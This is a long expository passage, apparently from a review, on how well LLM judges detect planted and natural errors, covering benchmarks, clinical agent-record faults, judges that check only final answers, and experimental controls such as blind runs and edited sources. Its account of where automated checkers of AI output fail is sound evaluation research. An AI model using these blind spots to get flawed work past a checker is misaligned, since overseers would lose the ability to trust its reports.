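Testing three kinds of error in each of four places takes 12 corrupted copies, plus four clean controls. If judges detect all three kinds more often towards the end of the answer, place probably matters in itself. If they do so only for number swaps, an average over all errors would hide that. Omissions need a separate comparison, because deleting the rust statement leaves the same three statements wherever it was. The question must also ask about the rust, since otherwise leaving it out is not an error.

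A test of how position affects detection must keep the error's consequences the same wherever it appears. Suppose a tester changes the second step of a ten-step calculation. If the later steps use the wrong value, the error spreads through them, and if they keep the right value, they contradict it. Either way, the judge gets several more chances to notice. An error in the last step has no later steps to reveal it, so early errors could be easier to catch for reasons unrelated to their position.

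The footbridge statements avoid this problem because no other statement depends on the number of rusted cables. The list leaves out the cost of the repairs because paying for them would make little sense if the inspector had found no rust. In a calculation, the tester can keep the consequences constant by grouping the false step with two steps that rely on it, then moving the whole block among calculations that don't use its result.

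Distance and length need separate tests. The tester varies distance by moving the matching sentence within the source while keeping the answer fixed, and varies length by adding neutral text without changing the distance. Adding neutral text is a milder change than placing the source among irrelevant documents.

If the true detection rates were 80% in one place and 90% in another, a tester would need about 200 independent items per place for an 80% chance of finding the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Using the same sources for every place can reduce that number, because differences between sources then affect every place equally.

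The tester should also ask the judge, in separate conversations, to identify any false statement and to grade the whole answer. If the judge locates late errors more often but takes off more marks for early ones, the apparent conflict between the two position experiments would come from their use of different kinds of verdict.

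## How detection changes with the strength of the judge

A judge's strength has several parts. *General capability* is how well the model reads, reasons and calculates across subjects. *Subject knowledge* is what it learned in training about the field of the text it grades. *Reasoning effort* is how much it reasons before giving a verdict, which testers can often set. *Grader training* is practice on answers that someone has already graded. Finding the wrong reopening date in the footbridge answer takes some arithmetic but almost no knowledge of bridges. A judge may need to know what a normal dose of potassium is to find a wrong one.

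Most comparisons change several of these at once, because a newer model is usually more capable, better informed and more used to long reasoning than the one it replaced. Nearly all the judges discussed below are general-purpose models, so their results give little evidence about the effect of grader training.

### Detection rates from 2024 to 2026

In 2024, leading models missed most of the errors in other models' answers. Kamoi and colleagues collected 900 answers by GPT-4 and Llama 2 70B for the ReaLMistake benchmark, and experts labelled the natural errors in them. The answers came from three tasks: writing a mathematics problem to a specification, checking a claim against evidence, and deciding whether a question rests on a factual mistake. Twelve models then judged whether each answer contained an error. The table shows results for the answers by GPT-4.

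| Judge | Errors detected, mathematics | Errors detected, fact checks | Errors detected, faulty questions | Fact-check flags that were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B | 75.3% | 83.2% | 79.3% | 62.4% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 35.9% | 38.6% | 26.4% | 78.2% |
| GPT-4, January 2024 version | 59.5% | 11.9% | 12.6% | 95.0% |
| Human experts | 81.8% | 95.5% | 86.4% | 95.5% |

Llama 2 70B, the weakest of the three models, had the highest detection rates. But 62.9% of the fact checks contained an error, so random flags would have been right about as often as Llama's. Its rates imply that it also flagged roughly 85% of the correct fact checks, which puts its balanced accuracy close to 0.5. GPT-4 flagged only about 1% of the correct ones. It could tell some wrong answers from right ones, but it set such a high threshold for flagging that it missed almost nine errors in ten. Kamoi and colleagues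 found the same tendency across all 12 models. Those ranked higher on a public leaderboard detected fewer of GPT-4's errors, but their flags were right more often.

Detection also depended on the strength of the model that made the error. The January 2024 version of GPT-4 detected 54.8% of the errors in Llama 2's fact checks, but only 11.9% of the errors in an earlier GPT-4's. Llama 2's mistakes may have been cruder, or the two versions of GPT-4 may have had the same blind spots.

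By late 2025, testers were giving judges whole scientific papers. *FLAWS* contains 713 machine-learning papers, each with an inserted error that undermines one of its main claims. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote 448 of the errors and GPT-5 wrote 265. Each judge listed suspicious passages, most suspicious first. GPT-5, the best of five judges, located 39.1% of the errors within ten guesses.

With three guesses, GPT-5 located 19.2% of the errors and Gemini 2.5 Pro 15.7%. Seven more guesses added 19.9 percentage points for GPT-5 and 4.1 for Gemini, so most of the gap between them at ten guesses comes from the extra seven. Extra guesses can also add reports that match no known error. In SPOT, a collection of natural errors in published papers, Son and colleagues found that only 6.1% of the errors o3 reported matched a known one.

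*Verifying the Verifiers* (Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott, 2026) reports much higher detection rates for recent models. Its benchmark, CRED (Classification of Research Errors and Defects), covers papers that estimate the effects of policies such as taxes and subsidies. The first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, detected about 30% of the errors in early 2025. The best models of February 2026 detected five in six, and Codex 5.6 Sol detected 99% in July 2026.

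The figures from the three benchmarks do not form one series, because almost everything about the tests differs.

| | ReaLMistake | FLAWS | CRED, for the 99% figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | Short answers by chatbots | Machine-learning papers | Policy-evaluation papers |
| Errors | Natural | Inserted by two models | One per paper, of a type in the CRED codebook |
| What counts as a catch | Calling the answer wrong | Quoting the faulty passage within ten guesses | Detecting the error under CRED's scoring method |

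A judge that doesn't know where the error is can succeed on ReaLMistake but would fail on FLAWS. ReaLMistake's answers are also far shorter than the papers in FLAWS. The best evidence of improvement comes from CRED alone, since it tests models from different dates on the same benchmark.

The 99% figure covers only papers with a single error. Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott found that detection falls when a paper contains several, as a real paper may. They used an earlier model, Codex 5.5, to measure how often reported errors were genuine, so there is no false-alarm rate to accompany the 99% figure. They tested papers with two errors on 18 of the 80 judge configurations and repeated runs on 10, and these tests do not yet include every new model. They also found that judges' stated confidence was too unreliable to decide which papers a person could skip.

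### Six judges on the same clinical faults

Comparing judges on identical items avoids these problems. For *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (November 2026), Neda Ghafouri took 193 correct records of agents using a patient database, made 416 copies with one fault each, and gave them to six judges with publicly available weights. The table shows the results when the judges received the full record and instructions to examine each step. The number in a model's name is its size in billions of parameters, the values that training adjusts.

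| Judge | Faults detected | False alarms | Difference over matched pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 87% | 13% | 0.67 |
| Qwen3 32B | 89% | 5% | 0.81 |
| gpt-oss 20B | 71% | 1% | 0.69 |
| gpt-oss 120B | 96% | 14% | 0.77 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 85% | 3% | 0.81 |
| MedGemma 27B | 78% | 3% | 0.73 |

The last column is the study's main measure. It differs slightly from the detection rate minus the false-alarm rate because it counts each correct record once for every faulty copy made from it.

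The larger model did better in both the Qwen3 and gpt-oss families, but for different reasons. Qwen3 32B detected about as many faults as Qwen3 8B and raised far fewer false alarms. gpt-oss 120B detected many more faults than gpt-oss 20B but also raised many more false alarms. The two gpt-oss models have almost the same *d*′ (about 2.9 for the 20B and 2.8 for the 120B), so much of the difference between them could be due to a lower threshold for flagging in the larger model. The comparison is rough because a false-alarm rate of 1% amounts to about two records.

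Medical training did not help. MedGemma, a version of Gemma 3 with additional medical training, scored 0.08 lower than Gemma. It missed four of the nine tenfold overdoses, while the other judges missed none. Nine overdoses are too few for a reliable miss rate, but the lower overall score is based on all 416 faults.

Detection depended more on what the judges were shown than on which judge was used. The next table averages results across the six judges under the same step-by-step instructions. It shows the difference over matched pairs separately for faults that left the agent's final answer unchanged and faults that changed it.

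| What the judge saw | Final answer unchanged | Final answer altered | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task and final answer | −0.01 | 0.00 | 54% |
| The agent's actions as well | 0.46 | 0.16 | 39% |
| The database's replies as well | 0.81 | 0.68 | 7% |
| The agent's reasoning as well | 0.81 | 0.59 | 6% |

Across all faults, adding the database's replies raised the score by 0.39, while the best and worst judges were only 0.14 apart when they saw the full record. The replies helped most with misreported values, because without them a judge had nothing to compare those values with. Adding the agent's reasoning then lowered the score on those faults by 0.18, possibly because it made the wrong values look better supported.

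The wording of the instructions mattered less. Ghafouri tried an overall question about correctness and safety, a request to examine each step, and a clinical safety checklist. When judges had the same information, changing the instructions changed the score by at most 0.10.

Two simpler methods also checked the faulty records. One was the original benchmark's grader, which compares results with reference answers and applies rules to the orders. The other was a program that checks individual steps against the full patient record.

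| Planted fault | Benchmark's grader | Rule-based checker | Average judge | Majority of judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong patient | 100% | 100% | 98% | 100% |
| Dose wrong by a factor of ten | 100% | 100% | 93% | 100% |
| Wrong unit | 100% | 30% | 99% | 100% |
| Test result ignored | 100% | 100% | 78% | 85% |
| Required test skipped | 0% | 100% | 95% | 95% |
| Value misreported | 100% | 70% | 49% | 35% |
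| Action reported but not done | 100% | 100% | 80% | 90% |
| Wrong code for a test, drug or referral | 100% | 0% | 95% | 100% |
| All faults | 91% | 71% | 84% | 87% |

The grader accepted all 38 records in which the agent had skipped a required blood test, because the final order was still correct. The checker missed every wrong code because it had no rule about codes. The judges did worst on misreported values. A majority vote did worse than the average judge on these errors, because when most judges miss a fault, the vote overrules the few that detected it.

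Flagging a record when either the checker or a majority of judges rejected it raised detection to 97% without needing the reference answers. However, the grader and the checker had an advantage over the judges, because Ghafouri used only correct records that both had already accepted, so neither could raise a false alarm on them.

### Why size and price do not rank judges

More expensive judges do not always catch more errors. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to general-purpose models and two commercial review tools. One of the tools, Refine.ink, cost about $50 per paper and caught 57 errors, while GPT-5.4 cost 13 cents per paper and caught 60. Refine.ink did find errors that the other systems missed, and combining its catches with those of the best single model raised the total more than adding any other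 system's catches did.

Newer versions and more reasoning did not reliably improve detection either. Claude Opus 4.8 with extended thinking caught 52 errors, compared with 59 for Claude Opus 4.6. High reasoning effort raised GPT-5.5's count from 66 to 71 but lowered GPT-5.4's from 60 to 56. Litvak warns that gaps of a few errors are not meaningful in a test this small.

Dev and colleagues found that Llama 4 Maverick, a relatively cheap model, tended to be the most reliable of their judges. In one test, they altered 16 records of AI agents so that each broke a rule. Llama 4 Maverick, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro each judged 14 correctly, while Claude Opus 4.5 judged 11 correctly. The 95% intervals overlap widely, at 64% to 97% for the first three and 44% to 86% for Opus. The result is a reason not to assume that a more expensive model judges better, but it does not show that a cheaper one does.

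The ranking of the judges also changed with the task. When Dev and colleagues edited agent records so that they met the rules, Opus judged 15 of 16 correctly and Gemini judged 12. Opus tended to miss violations, while Gemini tended to report violations that the edits had removed.

Small models can do well when they have an answer key. In *SLMJury*, Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026) tested 16 judges with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters on questions in mathematics, science and general reasoning. The judges saw the correct answer and graded the work of two other models, so the errors were natural rather than planted. With one-word verdicts, Phi-4 (14 billion parameters) was right 89.55% of the time and Phi-4-mini (3.8 billion) 88.22%. Qwen2.5-7B, nearly twice the size of Phi-4-mini, reached only 77.45%. Within the Qwen3 family, accuracy rose from 67.92% at 0.6 billion parameters to 87.56% at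 4 billion, but only to 89.51% at 14 billion.

The answer key probably explains part of this, because comparing two answers takes less ability than solving the problem. The accuracy figures also make the judges look better than they are. On GSM8K, a set of school math problems, the two graded models were right 95.45% and 82.49% of the time. A judge that accepted every answer would therefore have scored about 89%, roughly the same as the smallest Qwen3 judge, which scored 89.2%.

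Laddha and colleagues found that judges graded the stronger model's answers more accurately than the weaker model's. The gap was less than one percentage point for Qwen3-14B but 5 to 8 points for LLaMA-3.2-1B. Since the stronger model made fewer mistakes, the pattern suggests that the smallest judges err mostly by accepting wrong answers.

Among small models, that tendency varies with the model and the prompt. Prompting LLaMA-3.1-8B to be lenient cut its accuracy by 10 points, apparently because it accepted more wrong answers. Prompting Phi-4-mini to be strict cut its accuracy by 12 points when it reasoned at length, because it rejected more right answers. Qwen3-14B hardly changed under either prompt. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a survey of 58 studies of automatic checkers used in training models, concludes that whether a checker errs by accepting or rejecting depends on what it checks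 and who built it.

Laddha and colleagues also compared one-word verdicts with long reasoning. Of 13 judges, 8 did better with one word on mathematics, and 8 did better with long reasoning on general reasoning tasks. With long reasoning, Qwen3-4B improved from 71.43% to 94.55% on a test of what pronouns refer to, but Qwen2.5-3B fell from 91.29% to 79.52% on competition mathematics. Laddha and colleagues suggest that a judge with the answer key only needs to match a number in mathematics, so more reasoning adds little.

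Another explanation is that the one-word prompt told judges to look only at the final answer, while the longer prompt had them reason step by step. The scoring counted any answer with the right final result as correct, so a judge that rejected one because of a faulty step would have lost marks for noticing a real error.

### When strong judges catch almost everything

Once strong judges catch nearly every planted error, the detection rate no longer separates them. If one judge detects 97% of errors and another 99%, then on a test of 100 errors the first would miss about three and the second about one, a difference that could easily be due to chance. To have an 80% chance of finding that difference at the usual 5% significance level, a tester would need about 770 independent errors per judge.

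Litvak hit this ceiling with the first version of the psychology test, whose errors were too basic to separate the models. Litvak then created errors that were harder to catch, often by deleting information. In one paper, the deleted sentence explained how the researchers had calculated their main measure. The systems caught between 30 and 71 of the 100 errors in the revised test.

The harder test separates the systems again. Litvak revised the errors until the test was difficult enough, so GPT-5.5's overall rate of 71% depends partly on when the revisions stopped and does not estimate how many errors it would catch in ordinary papers. The kind of error also changed. All seven errors that every system missed were omissions, such as a deleted statement that the researchers had reported all their measures. A judge that is good at finding false statements could rank lower on such a test even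 if it still finds them just as well.

False alarms can also distinguish between judges that catch nearly every planted error. *A semi-autonomous multi-agent pipeline for high-energy astrophysics research* (Zhou, 2026) describes AI agents that write their own tools for analysing X-ray data. Zhou planted 65 defects in the tools. Automatic checks stopped 18 of them, and a model that reviewed the code caught 46 of the remaining 47, or 98%. But the reviewer also rejected 40 of 69 correct changes, so its balanced accuracy was only about 0.70.

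Whether that is acceptable depends on what happens after a rejection. In Zhou's system, the coding agent can usually revise its work and resubmit it, with a default limit of five submissions in total, so a false alarm often wastes time and money but doesn't cause the tool to be lost. In a benchmark, a false alarm would mark a correct answer wrong.

Litvak did not measure false alarms, and the systems that caught the most errors generally made more comments. GPT-5.5 with high reasoning effort made 512 comments on the ten papers, or about seven for every planted error it caught. Claude Opus 4.8 made 227, or about four for every one it caught. Some of the other comments may have been correct, because the papers had faults of their own that nobody had catalogued.

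The measured benefit of combining judges depends partly on how their results are combined. Litvak found that 11 systems together caught 93 errors, compared with 71 for the best one. Litvak counted an error as caught if any system mentioned it, so adding a system could never lower the total. The systems also made 3,641 comments in all, which a reader would have to search to find the 93 errors. In the clinical study, combining six judges raised the main score only from 0.81 to 0.85. In SLMJury, the best panel of three beat the best single judge by 0.06 percentage points. Those panels decided by majority vote, which helps little when the judges make the same mistakes.

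## Catching an error without understanding the context

A judge can flag nearly every planted error and still make little use of the source. It may already know the fact, or notice that the answer contradicts itself. The tester may have left a trace in the wording that reveals the error (a construction artefact). The judge may also check only the final answer against a result it already knows, or flag most of what it reads.

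| Route | Corrupted answer | Why the judge can flag it without the source |
|---|---|---|
| Stored knowledge | The *Titanic* sank in 1922. | It learned the true date, 1912, in training. |
| Contradiction inside the answer | The bridge closed in March 2019 and reopened in May 2018. | A bridge cannot reopen before it closes. |
| Construction artefact | "The council closed it because flooding had damaged the foundations", in a test where every correct answer has two or three words | The length gives it away. |
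| Known final answer | A page of working concludes that 17 × 6 = 112. | The judge multiplies 17 by 6 itself and ignores the working. |
| Habit of flagging | The bridge reopened in May 2021. | The judge would have flagged May 2020 too. |

Contradictions within an answer are a bigger problem with planted errors than with natural ones. A tester who changes one statement may leave another that depends on it unchanged, which gives the judge a clue that natural errors often lack. Kumar and colleagues gave a judge answers in which people had marked 562 natural errors, but not the sources. The judge found 65% of the errors. Adding a detector for contradictions within the answer reduced this to 30% and cut false alarms by about two-thirds. The answers were internally consistent even though they contradicted their sources.

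Judges also differ in how readily they flag solutions. In *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026), three models checked the same 300 solutions for shortcuts that avoid the reasoning a problem is meant to test. Gemini and Claude each flagged about 26%, and GPT-5.2 flagged 46%. On a test that contained only flawed solutions, GPT-5.2 would probably have looked like the best judge, whether or not it had read more carefully.

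### Traces in the wording

Hallucination detectors are programs designed to recognise when a language model has made something up. Hussain and Kantarcioglu (2026) tested 22 of them in *PARALLAX* on six collections of questions and answers. Most examine a model's internal activity or word probabilities, so they are not LLM judges, but they can exploit the same flaws in test items.

In four of the collections, the prompt contained both the correct answer and the false one. The researchers built a baseline that measures only how similar the two answers are in wording. They scored everything by AUROC, where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect separation scores 1. The baseline scored 0.98 on HaluEval, 0.89 on a legal collection, 0.71 on a medical one and 0.69 on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions.

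The baseline's scores explained 81% of the variation in the detectors' scores on these four collections, compared with 8% on the other two, where models had written their answers freely. One detector, DRIFT, scored 0.96 on the usual form of HaluEval and 0.62 when the researchers had the model write its own answers to the same questions.

The 81% does not mean that most detectors were exploiting the wording, because many scored close to 0.5 even on HaluEval and so missed the easy clue as well as the hard one. The difference between the two groups of collections is also less clear than it seems. In the full results, the baseline scores 0.77 on one of the two collections where it was supposed to be at chance. Finally, the baseline compares two answers, while a judge often sees only one.

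Kumar and colleagues provide more direct evidence that judges can do well on HaluEval without reading the source. They gave a judge only the answer, and it reached a balanced accuracy of 0.790. Adding the question lowered this to 0.645, and adding the supporting text raised it to 0.852.

Kumar and colleagues suggest that the question led the judge to produce its own answer and flag anything different. The judge flagged 54% of the correct answers when it was given the question and 20% when it wasn't, though the two prompts also differed in wording, so the question may not be the only cause. Their explanation could account for why the judge did worse with the question, but not why it did so well without it. A judge that hasn't been given the question has little basis for assessing an answer, unless the answer is a complete claim that it can check from memory. ChatGPT wrote the false answers,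 and their wording probably helped the judge.

### Checking the result instead of the working

A worked solution to a mathematics problem has no separate source, but it can be similarly unclear whether the judge followed the reasoning or just checked the result. This matters for CoT-Pass@k, a metric that counts a solution only if the final answer is right and an LLM judge approves the chain of thought (CoT). The metric is supposed to exclude lucky guesses.

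To audit it, Taşaltı and colleagues damaged the working and the final answer separately. As described earlier, changing one number in the working made almost no difference to the judges. The table adds the other three kinds of damage and shows the percentage of the 720 solutions that each judge accepted, by majority vote over three runs.

| Version of the solution | V4-Flash | Qwen3.6 | R1-distill |
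|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 93 | 98 | 90 |
| One number changed in the working | 93 | 98 | 92 |
| Last quarter of the working removed | 85 | 92 | 87 |
| Only the final answer changed | 18 | 34 | 71 |
| The same wrong answer substituted throughout the working | 25 | 54 | 62 |

V4-Flash and Qwen3.6 accepted the last version more often than the one above it, even though more of its working is wrong. If they had been checking the steps, they should have rejected it at least as often. Some of their rejections in the fourth row must therefore have come from noticing that the working and the final answer disagreed.

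That mismatch can't explain every rejection, because Qwen3.6 still rejected 46% of the solutions in which the wrong answer appeared throughout. It may have solved the problem itself and compared results, or found calculations that no longer worked. The size of the error also mattered. Qwen3.6 accepted 71% of these solutions when the wrong answer was within 1% of the right value, but only 26% when it was more than double the right value.

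By contrast, R1-distill, the judge that the metric specifies, accepted most wrong answers of both kinds, but slightly fewer when the error ran through the working.

Taşaltı and colleagues did not check by hand whether later steps used the altered number in the second row, so it may sometimes have been only in a side remark. A lenient reader could forgive such an error, although the judges were asked whether the solution was free of errors in reasoning. Mittal and Arike found that when one judge, o4-mini, accepted a faulty step, its explanation tended to use general phrases such as "a valid next step" instead of checking the step against the earlier ones.

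These failures make the metric hard to interpret. With 64 attempts at each problem, requiring the judge's approval lowered scores by an average of 19.7 percentage points for an older generation of models, but by only 4.1 points for newer ones. The newer models may reason more soundly, or they may write working that agrees better with their answers, and a judge that mainly checks for agreement can't distinguish between the two.

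### The same judges with and without the source

The most direct way to find out whether a judge uses the source is to remove it. Kumar and colleagues did this with Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 on 1,100 claims, each either supported or not supported by a document. The judges' balanced accuracy was 0.565 to 0.587 without the document and 0.775 to 0.795 with it.

The worst judge with the document therefore scored well above the best judge without it. Opus costs 10 to 17 times as much as Gemini 2.5 Flash, but without the document it scored only 0.012 higher. A more capable judge can reason better about the claim, but it can't work out what a document says without seeing it.

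Much of the improvement came from fewer false alarms. With the document, Gemini flagged 15% of the supported claims, compared with 43% without it. Its detection rate, calculated from these figures and its balanced accuracy, rose from about 58% to 74%.

A judge that has the source may not use it. Supporting text raised balanced accuracy only from 0.614 to 0.639 on one set of dialogues, and from 0.689 to 0.700 on summaries of long documents. In *Does Context Matter?*, Xu, Bansal and colleagues (2025) gave 20 judges the source and asked them to choose between two answers. The best judge, OpenAI's o1, consistently made the right choice in about 55% of 2,000 pairs. However, o1 is an older model, and some of the pairs differed in completeness or brevity rather than truth.

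### One matching passage can be enough

Even a judge that uses the source may need very little of it. Kumar and colleagues took 166 answers and, for each claim in them, picked out the three source sentences closest to it. These sentences made up 11% of the source. The next table compares a judge given only these sentences with one given the whole source.

| What the judge saw | Errors detected | False alarms per error-free answer |
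|---|---|---|
| The whole source | 92.7% | 3.36 |
| Only the closest sentences (11%) | 90.8% | 3.73 |
| Everything except those sentences | 87.0% | Nearly three times as many as with the whole source |

The judge kept 98% of its detection rate when it saw only the relevant sentences, about a ninth of the text. But it also kept 94% when it saw everything except those sentences, though many of those catches were probably lucky because it flagged so much. The false alarms are better evidence that the judge relied mostly on the relevant sentences. They rose only slightly when it saw those sentences alone, and almost tripled when it saw everything else.

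If a judge can detect errors nearly as well without seeing 89% of the source, its detection rate can't show that it understood the 89%. For instance, a judge can reject the claim that four of the footbridge's cables had rusted without knowing why the bridge closed or when it reopened.

Finding the right sentences in the source seems to have been easy for judges. When Kumar and colleagues hid the true source among ten irrelevant documents, the detection rate fell by only about five percentage points. This weakens the objection that the researchers did part of the judge's work by picking out those sentences, and that a judge that sees the whole source might need some understanding to find them.

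A much simpler program also matched an LLM judge on this kind of task. Kumar and colleagues built it from a small entailment model, which only decides whether one statement follows from another, and used it to compare the claims in an answer with sentences in the source. On 390 answers that stayed close to the source's wording, the program found 93% of the errors and the LLM judge found 92%, and the program raised fewer false alarms. The program did badly on summaries, which restated the source more freely. It flagged 96% of the false summaries but also 92% of the correct ones, apparently because it treated paraphrases as unsupported.

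The comparison of the whole source with its closest sentences used natural errors and comes from a single run with one judge. A judge is likely to need even less of the source to catch a planted error that changes one number or name, because the source usually still contains the original sentence to compare it with.

### Scrambled questions and answers

A judge that understands the question, the answer and the source should give a low rating when they don't fit together. Šindelář and Bojar (2025), in *Overview of the Sensemaking Task at the ELOQUENT 2025 Lab*, tested this in a shared evaluation exercise at the CLEF conference. Three judges rated answers from 0 to 100 on materials that included textbooks, a lecture and political fact-checks. The organisers then corrupted some of the items by shuffling the words of the answer or replacing the source with an unrelated one.

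| Judge | Average rating, intact items | Average rating, broken items |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 83 | 33 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 66 | 13 |
| Mistral-7B | 62 | 55 |

The broken items should have scored close to 0, but Mistral hardly distinguished them from the intact ones. The results combine shuffled answers with swapped sources, so they don't show which was harder to notice. A shuffled answer still contains all the right words, so a judge that relies mainly on familiar vocabulary may score it highly.

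Two other tests used scrambled or unrelated questions, and answers that belonged to a different question. The paper's text and table captions are inconsistent about which results belong to which test. The judges' average ratings were between 26 and 59 in one set of results and between 49 and 67 in the other.

Some of the high ratings were deserved. One question asked how genetically modified bacteria produce human insulin, but the source was about a Czech political party's election committee. GPT-4.1-nano, acting as the student, replied that the text did not contain the answer, and Gemma correctly gave it 100. Another student model explained how insulin is made, and Gemma gave that answer 95, although nothing in the source supported it.

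These were small models, and stronger judges may do much better. A judge that behaves like this could still catch many planted errors by recognising false facts or contradictions. Including a few scrambled items in the test can show, with little extra effort, whether the judge is reading the text at all.

### Four controls

Testers can close off most of the routes around the source with four controls.

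The tester first does a blind run, which removes the source, keeps the rest of the prompt the same, and has the judge grade both the corrupted answers and the clean controls. If balanced accuracy in this run is well above 0.5, the judge is detecting the errors from something other than the source. In HaluEval, the question alone changed the judge's behaviour so much that a further run without the question may also be useful.

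The second control changes the source so that a true answer becomes false. In the original footbridge passage, the bridge closed in March 2019 and reopened fourteen months later. The tester writes a second version in which it reopened after twenty-six months, then pairs each version with both answers.

| Answer | Source says fourteen months | Source says twenty-six months |
|---|---|---|
| It reopened in May 2020. | True | False |
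| It reopened in May 2021. | False | True |

Suppose a judge ignores the source. It flags "May 2020" with some probability *p* and "May 2021" with some probability *q*, whichever source is in front of it. Each answer is false once and true once, so

detection rate = false-alarm rate = (*p* + *q*) / 2

balanced accuracy = 0.5

This holds whatever *p* and *q* are. Stored knowledge, odd wording and a tendency to flag answers can therefore raise the judge's detection rate, but not its balanced accuracy. Reacting only to a clumsy edit in the source can't raise balanced accuracy either, because each source appears with one true answer and one false one.

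The edited sources still need checking. *RAG-Stress* (2026) describes a test of question-answering models, not judges, that used passages edited to support a different answer. Annotators checked 1,000 of the edits and found that 11.9%, about one in eight, failed at least one of four requirements: the passage had to support the new answer, keep the original relation between the facts, read fluently and not give away the old answer.

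Small edits to a source test comprehension better than replacing it does. In *Evidence Absence Is Not Evidence Insufficiency* (2026), researchers paired 114 claims first with adequate evidence and then with inadequate evidence. The model became less confident in its original verdict, as it should have. But the two passages also differed in other ways, so the drop in confidence can't be attributed to their meaning alone.

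Shah and colleagues get a similar effect by changing only a date in the question. An answer that cites an old technical standard is wrong if the question asks about a date after the standard was replaced, and right if it asks about an earlier date. In a pilot, a model with 32 billion parameters flagged almost every old citation regardless of the date in the question. The four judges in the main experiment passed nearly all of these controls. They still seem to have relied partly on a shortcut, because whenever they mistook an update for a replacement, the old and new documents had almost identical titles.

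The third control is to invent the facts, as in the footbridge passage, so that the judge cannot rely on stored knowledge. Invented facts also make the changed-source control fairer. If the tester edited a history book to say that the *Titanic* sank in 1922, a judge might reject "1922" because it conflicts with stored knowledge, and lose marks for a false alarm even though it had read the passage correctly. Lee and colleagues found this kind of conflict when they swapped the answer key. Inventing the facts does not remove contradictions or clues in the wording, so the tester still needs the other controls.

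The fourth control is to plant errors that no single passage contradicts. The tester puts the closing date near the start of a long source and the fourteen-month delay near the end, and makes sure May 2020 appears nowhere. To check that both passages are necessary, the tester runs the judge twice more, once without each passage. If the judge can still tell true dates from false ones, there is another clue somewhere. The two passages should not share an unusual word or marker, because a judge could then find them by matching text, as it could in Wan and Chen's test with long stories.

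### Subtracting blind from informed detection

Suppose a tester gives a judge 100 corrupted answers and 100 clean controls, all about invented places, first without the source and then with it.

| | Blind | Informed | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrupted answers flagged (*H*) | 40% | 85% | +45 points |
| Clean controls flagged (*F*) | 30% | 5% | −25 points |
| *H* − *F* | 10 points | 80 points | +70 points |

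The judge's detection rate was 45 points higher with the source than without it, but this difference understates what the source contributed. Without the source, the judge flagged many answers more or less at random, and some of them happened to be wrong. Comparing *H* − *F* instead accounts for these lucky detections and gives a difference of 70 points. Balanced accuracy rose from 0.55 to 0.90.

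Scoring a judge by its detection rate instead of *H* − *F* can reverse the result. Kumar and colleagues tested a judge on a set of news summaries. Without the article, it flagged 93% of the faulty sentences and 80% of the correct ones. With the article, it flagged 84% and 31%. Access to the article lowered the detection rate but raised *H* − *F* from 13 points to 54.

A large difference shows that the source improved the judge's verdicts, but not how many of the errors the judge caught by using the source. The 562 natural errors mentioned earlier illustrate this. Kumar and colleagues report how many the judge found in each condition and how many in only one, which is enough to fill in this table.

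| | Found with the source | Missed with the source |
|---|---|---|
| Found without the source | 341 | 25 |
| Missed without the source | 173 | 23 |

The detection rate rose by 26 percentage points, a net gain of 148 errors caught. The informed judge may have caught the 341 errors in the first cell by comparing them with the source, or in the same way it did without the source. It could therefore have used the source to catch as few as 173 errors (31% of the total) or as many as all 514 it caught (91%).

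These counts also depend on how the researchers matched complaints to marked errors. Under another rule, which gave credit whenever the judge's quoted text overlapped with the error, the blind judge was credited with finding 95% of the errors and the informed judge 92%. The blind judge quoted so much of each answer that some overlap with the error was almost certain.

Part of the difference may also come from having any source at all. On a smaller sample of the same collection, Kumar and colleagues gave the judge a source from a different item. Its detection rate rose from 61% with no source to 76%, and its false alarms rose from 12.4 to 20.9 per error-free answer. With the right source, it detected 92% of the errors and raised 7.5 false alarms per error-free answer. Some of the extra detections with a source may therefore come from flagging more, so a tester should include a run with the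 wrong source as well as one with none.

The difference also doesn't show whether the judge understood the source or only matched one sentence with another. To test this, the tester has to split the errors by how much of the source a judge needs to catch them. Suppose half of the 100 corrupted answers contradict a single passage and the other half require two passages to catch, and that the informed judge flags 95% of the first group and 75% of the second. If the other rates are the same for both groups, the source contributed 80 percentage points for the one-passage errors and 60 for the two-passage errors. The 60 points are better evidence of comprehension, because the judge had to combine two facts to catch those errors, but they don't show whether it understood the rest of the source.

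## Understanding the text without reporting the error

A judge can also understand a text without reporting an error in it. A judge that accepts the footbridge answer with the wrong year may have failed to work out the date from the source. Or it may have worked out the date and treated the difference as a slip, or never checked the year because the question seemed to be mainly about why the bridge closed. The verdict is the same in all three cases. Reading researchers ran into this problem in the 1970s, when they began planting errors in texts for children and students.

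### Planted errors in reading research

These researchers studied *comprehension monitoring*, which is how readers keep track of whether they understand what they are reading. They put a contradiction or another fault into a passage and took a reader's failure to mention it as a sign of poor monitoring.

Markman (1979), in *Realizing That You Don't Understand*, gave schoolchildren essays that contradicted themselves. Even 12-year-olds judged that many of the essays made sense, although the contradictions seemed obvious. Yet the children remembered the information, could draw the necessary inferences, and were not generally reluctant to question the experimenter. Markman concluded that to notice a contradiction, a reader has to store both statements, draw any inference that connects them, hold both in mind and compare them. The children could take these steps but did not do so unprompted.

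Adults also miss planted errors. Baker and Anderson (1981), in *Effects of Inconsistent Information on Text Processing*, summarise a 1979 experiment in which Baker gave college students six passages, each with a misused connecting word, an unclear reference or an inconsistent fact. The students first read the passages without knowing about the faults. Even when Baker later told them and asked them to find the faults, they identified only 38%. Their answers about the passages suggested that many had dealt with a fault without recognising it. Some had made an inference that removed the problem or had read the text in a way the writer did not intend. Others had decided that the problem was too trivial to resolve.

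Baker and Anderson then looked for signs that students noticed contradictions while reading. They showed 90 students history passages on a computer, one sentence at a time, and recorded how long each sentence stayed on the screen. One passage said that all industries were privately owned and, just after, that the government owned the textile industry. Students spent longer on sentences that conflicted with something they had read. When the second sentence of a paragraph contradicted the first, 31% went straight back to reread the first, compared with 7.5% when the two agreed.

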